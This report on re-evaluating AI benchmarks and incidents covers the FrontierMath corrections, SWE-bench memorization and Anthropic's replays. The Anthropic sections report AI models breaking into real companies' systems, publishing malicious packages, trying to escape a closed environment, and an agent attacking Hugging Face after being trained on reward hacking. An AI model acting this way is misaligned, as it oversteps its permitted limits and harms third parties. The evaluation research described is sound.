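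### Correcting FrontierMath

Rescoring saved answers can be enough when the fault is in the grader. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that one of two faulty problems found in January 2026 had a faulty grader. Epoch regraded the answers it had saved from earlier runs and found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings had solved the problem.

The other problem had an error in its wording. Epoch could not reuse the saved answers, because the models had tried to solve the wrong problem. It corrected the text and ran the problem again with every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. Rerunning only the stronger models saved work, but a weaker model that could have solved the corrected problem would still have a score that is slightly too low.

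These were early signs of a much larger problem. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review with AI tools had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised corrected scores once people had checked the results. Its 12 June revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

Epoch could review the problems because it had kept their statements and answers, and readers can still consult the old version of the benchmark. If only the expected answer to a problem was wrong, saved submissions would be enough to correct a model's score, but a change to the problem's wording would require new runs. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch recalculated scores for only some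 notable models, so someone comparing an old model with a new one needs to check that both scores come from the same version.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified led it to abandon the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described a review of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the code, and others checked for features that the description never mentioned.

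The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose which problems to audit by looking at one model's failures, so the 59.4% is weak evidence of how many of the other 362 are flawed.

OpenAI used the repeated o3 runs to choose which tasks to inspect, and the engineers used the stored descriptions, tests and original human fixes to judge whether a test was fair. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. In a transcript of its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen information about the solution during training.

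OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Rescoring the old runs without the flawed tasks wouldn't correct for this, and neither would rerunning the evaluation, because the models could still reproduce memorized answers. Measuring how well they program requires new tasks. OpenAI recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of memorization.

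### Replaying Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic couldn't repeat its 2026 break-ins at real companies, but it had the transcripts and could still run the models. It restarted each model from chosen points in its transcript, sometimes after editing what the model had seen. This method, called resampling, can test an explanation that the original transcript only suggests.

When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the point where the internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. It never backed off when the transcript contained a fictitious company name. It always backed off when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real.

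Despite the low rate, the model might eventually have stopped. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have about a 90% chance of stopping within 400 actions. But if it tended to make the same decision each time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Mythos 5 responded differently. Anthropic replayed the point where the model was about to commit to publishing malicious software. When given evidence that the system was real, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time. An explicit message that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

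Information about permission changed Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that the company was real. The model interacted with the real company's site in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. A developer with only the original transcripts could easily have chosen the same remedy for all three models.

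These replays can't show how often a break-in would occur if the models started afresh, because each replay begins many steps into the task and the model's earlier actions may influence what it does next. In longer replays, another Claude model had to invent the replies from outside systems. The problem is greater when a newer model continues an older one's transcript. Opus 5 always declined to proceed at one decision point in the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost always went ahead at a point in the research model's transcript.

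### The simulated repeat

To test models from the beginning, Anthropic built a new cyber exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. An AI system acting as an automated auditor created the environment and played the other people. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

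This was a conceptual replication, and Anthropic has several reasons to doubt that its rates predict real behaviour. The auditor tries to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Anthropic also doesn't know how often users will give a model an impossible task with unclear limits.

The hardest problem is that the models were right to suspect a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. If clumsy messages from the auditor revealed the simulation, the model's conclusion was justified and its behaviour is less worrying. But Mythos 5 had wrongly drawn the same conclusion on the real internet, so Anthropic can't dismiss the result.

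The comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves, because every model faced the same auditor. But if each model had 150 runs, the standard error of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would be more than 5 points, so their scores of 31% and 33% don't show which is safer. Anthropic also warns against relying on the exact order of the models.

Its second simulation, of attempts to escape a closed environment, is a good reason for that caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to escape, but its chart shows a rate of 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

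Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38% of runs. This result supports the idea that such training can lead to this kind of attack, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI's models attacked.

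### When the model is no longer available

Developers eventually retire models, so an old test may still be available when the model is not. When METR introduced its larger set of tasks, it remeasured only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Of the rest, some were no longer public, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and others had never been close to the best models of their time.

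An evaluator can still rescore the old runs. METR's March correction was able to cover 2023 versions of GPT-4 because it needed only their stored results. Investigators can also search old transcripts for new kinds of behaviour, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI, but they can't replay a deactivated model's decisions.

Converting the old score to the new scale may not work, even with data from models evaluated on both tests. In METR's figures, GPT-5's time horizon was 55% higher on the new tasks than on the old ones, while that of one version of GPT-4 was 57% lower. No single conversion factor could fit both, so an estimate for a retired model would depend heavily on which surviving model the evaluator chose for comparison.

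A successor model is also a poor substitute, because a score for checkpoint 9 couldn't confirm checkpoint 7's score of 31.0%. If a product is still sold under the old name, the auditor should first compare its answers with saved answers from the original model to check whether the model has changed.

When the developer has kept the weights but won't give outsiders access, the auditor can write the test plan and ask the developer to run it and return every transcript. She would have to trust the developer to use the right model, unless it let her watch or proved which weights it had loaded.

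Running a new test is much easier before a model becomes unavailable. METR ran its new tasks on one version of GPT-4 and on OpenAI's o1-preview while both were still available. It used the old harness because it wasn't yet using Inspect for those models. The invented company could likewise run any new cyber tasks on checkpoint 7 before it deletes the weights.
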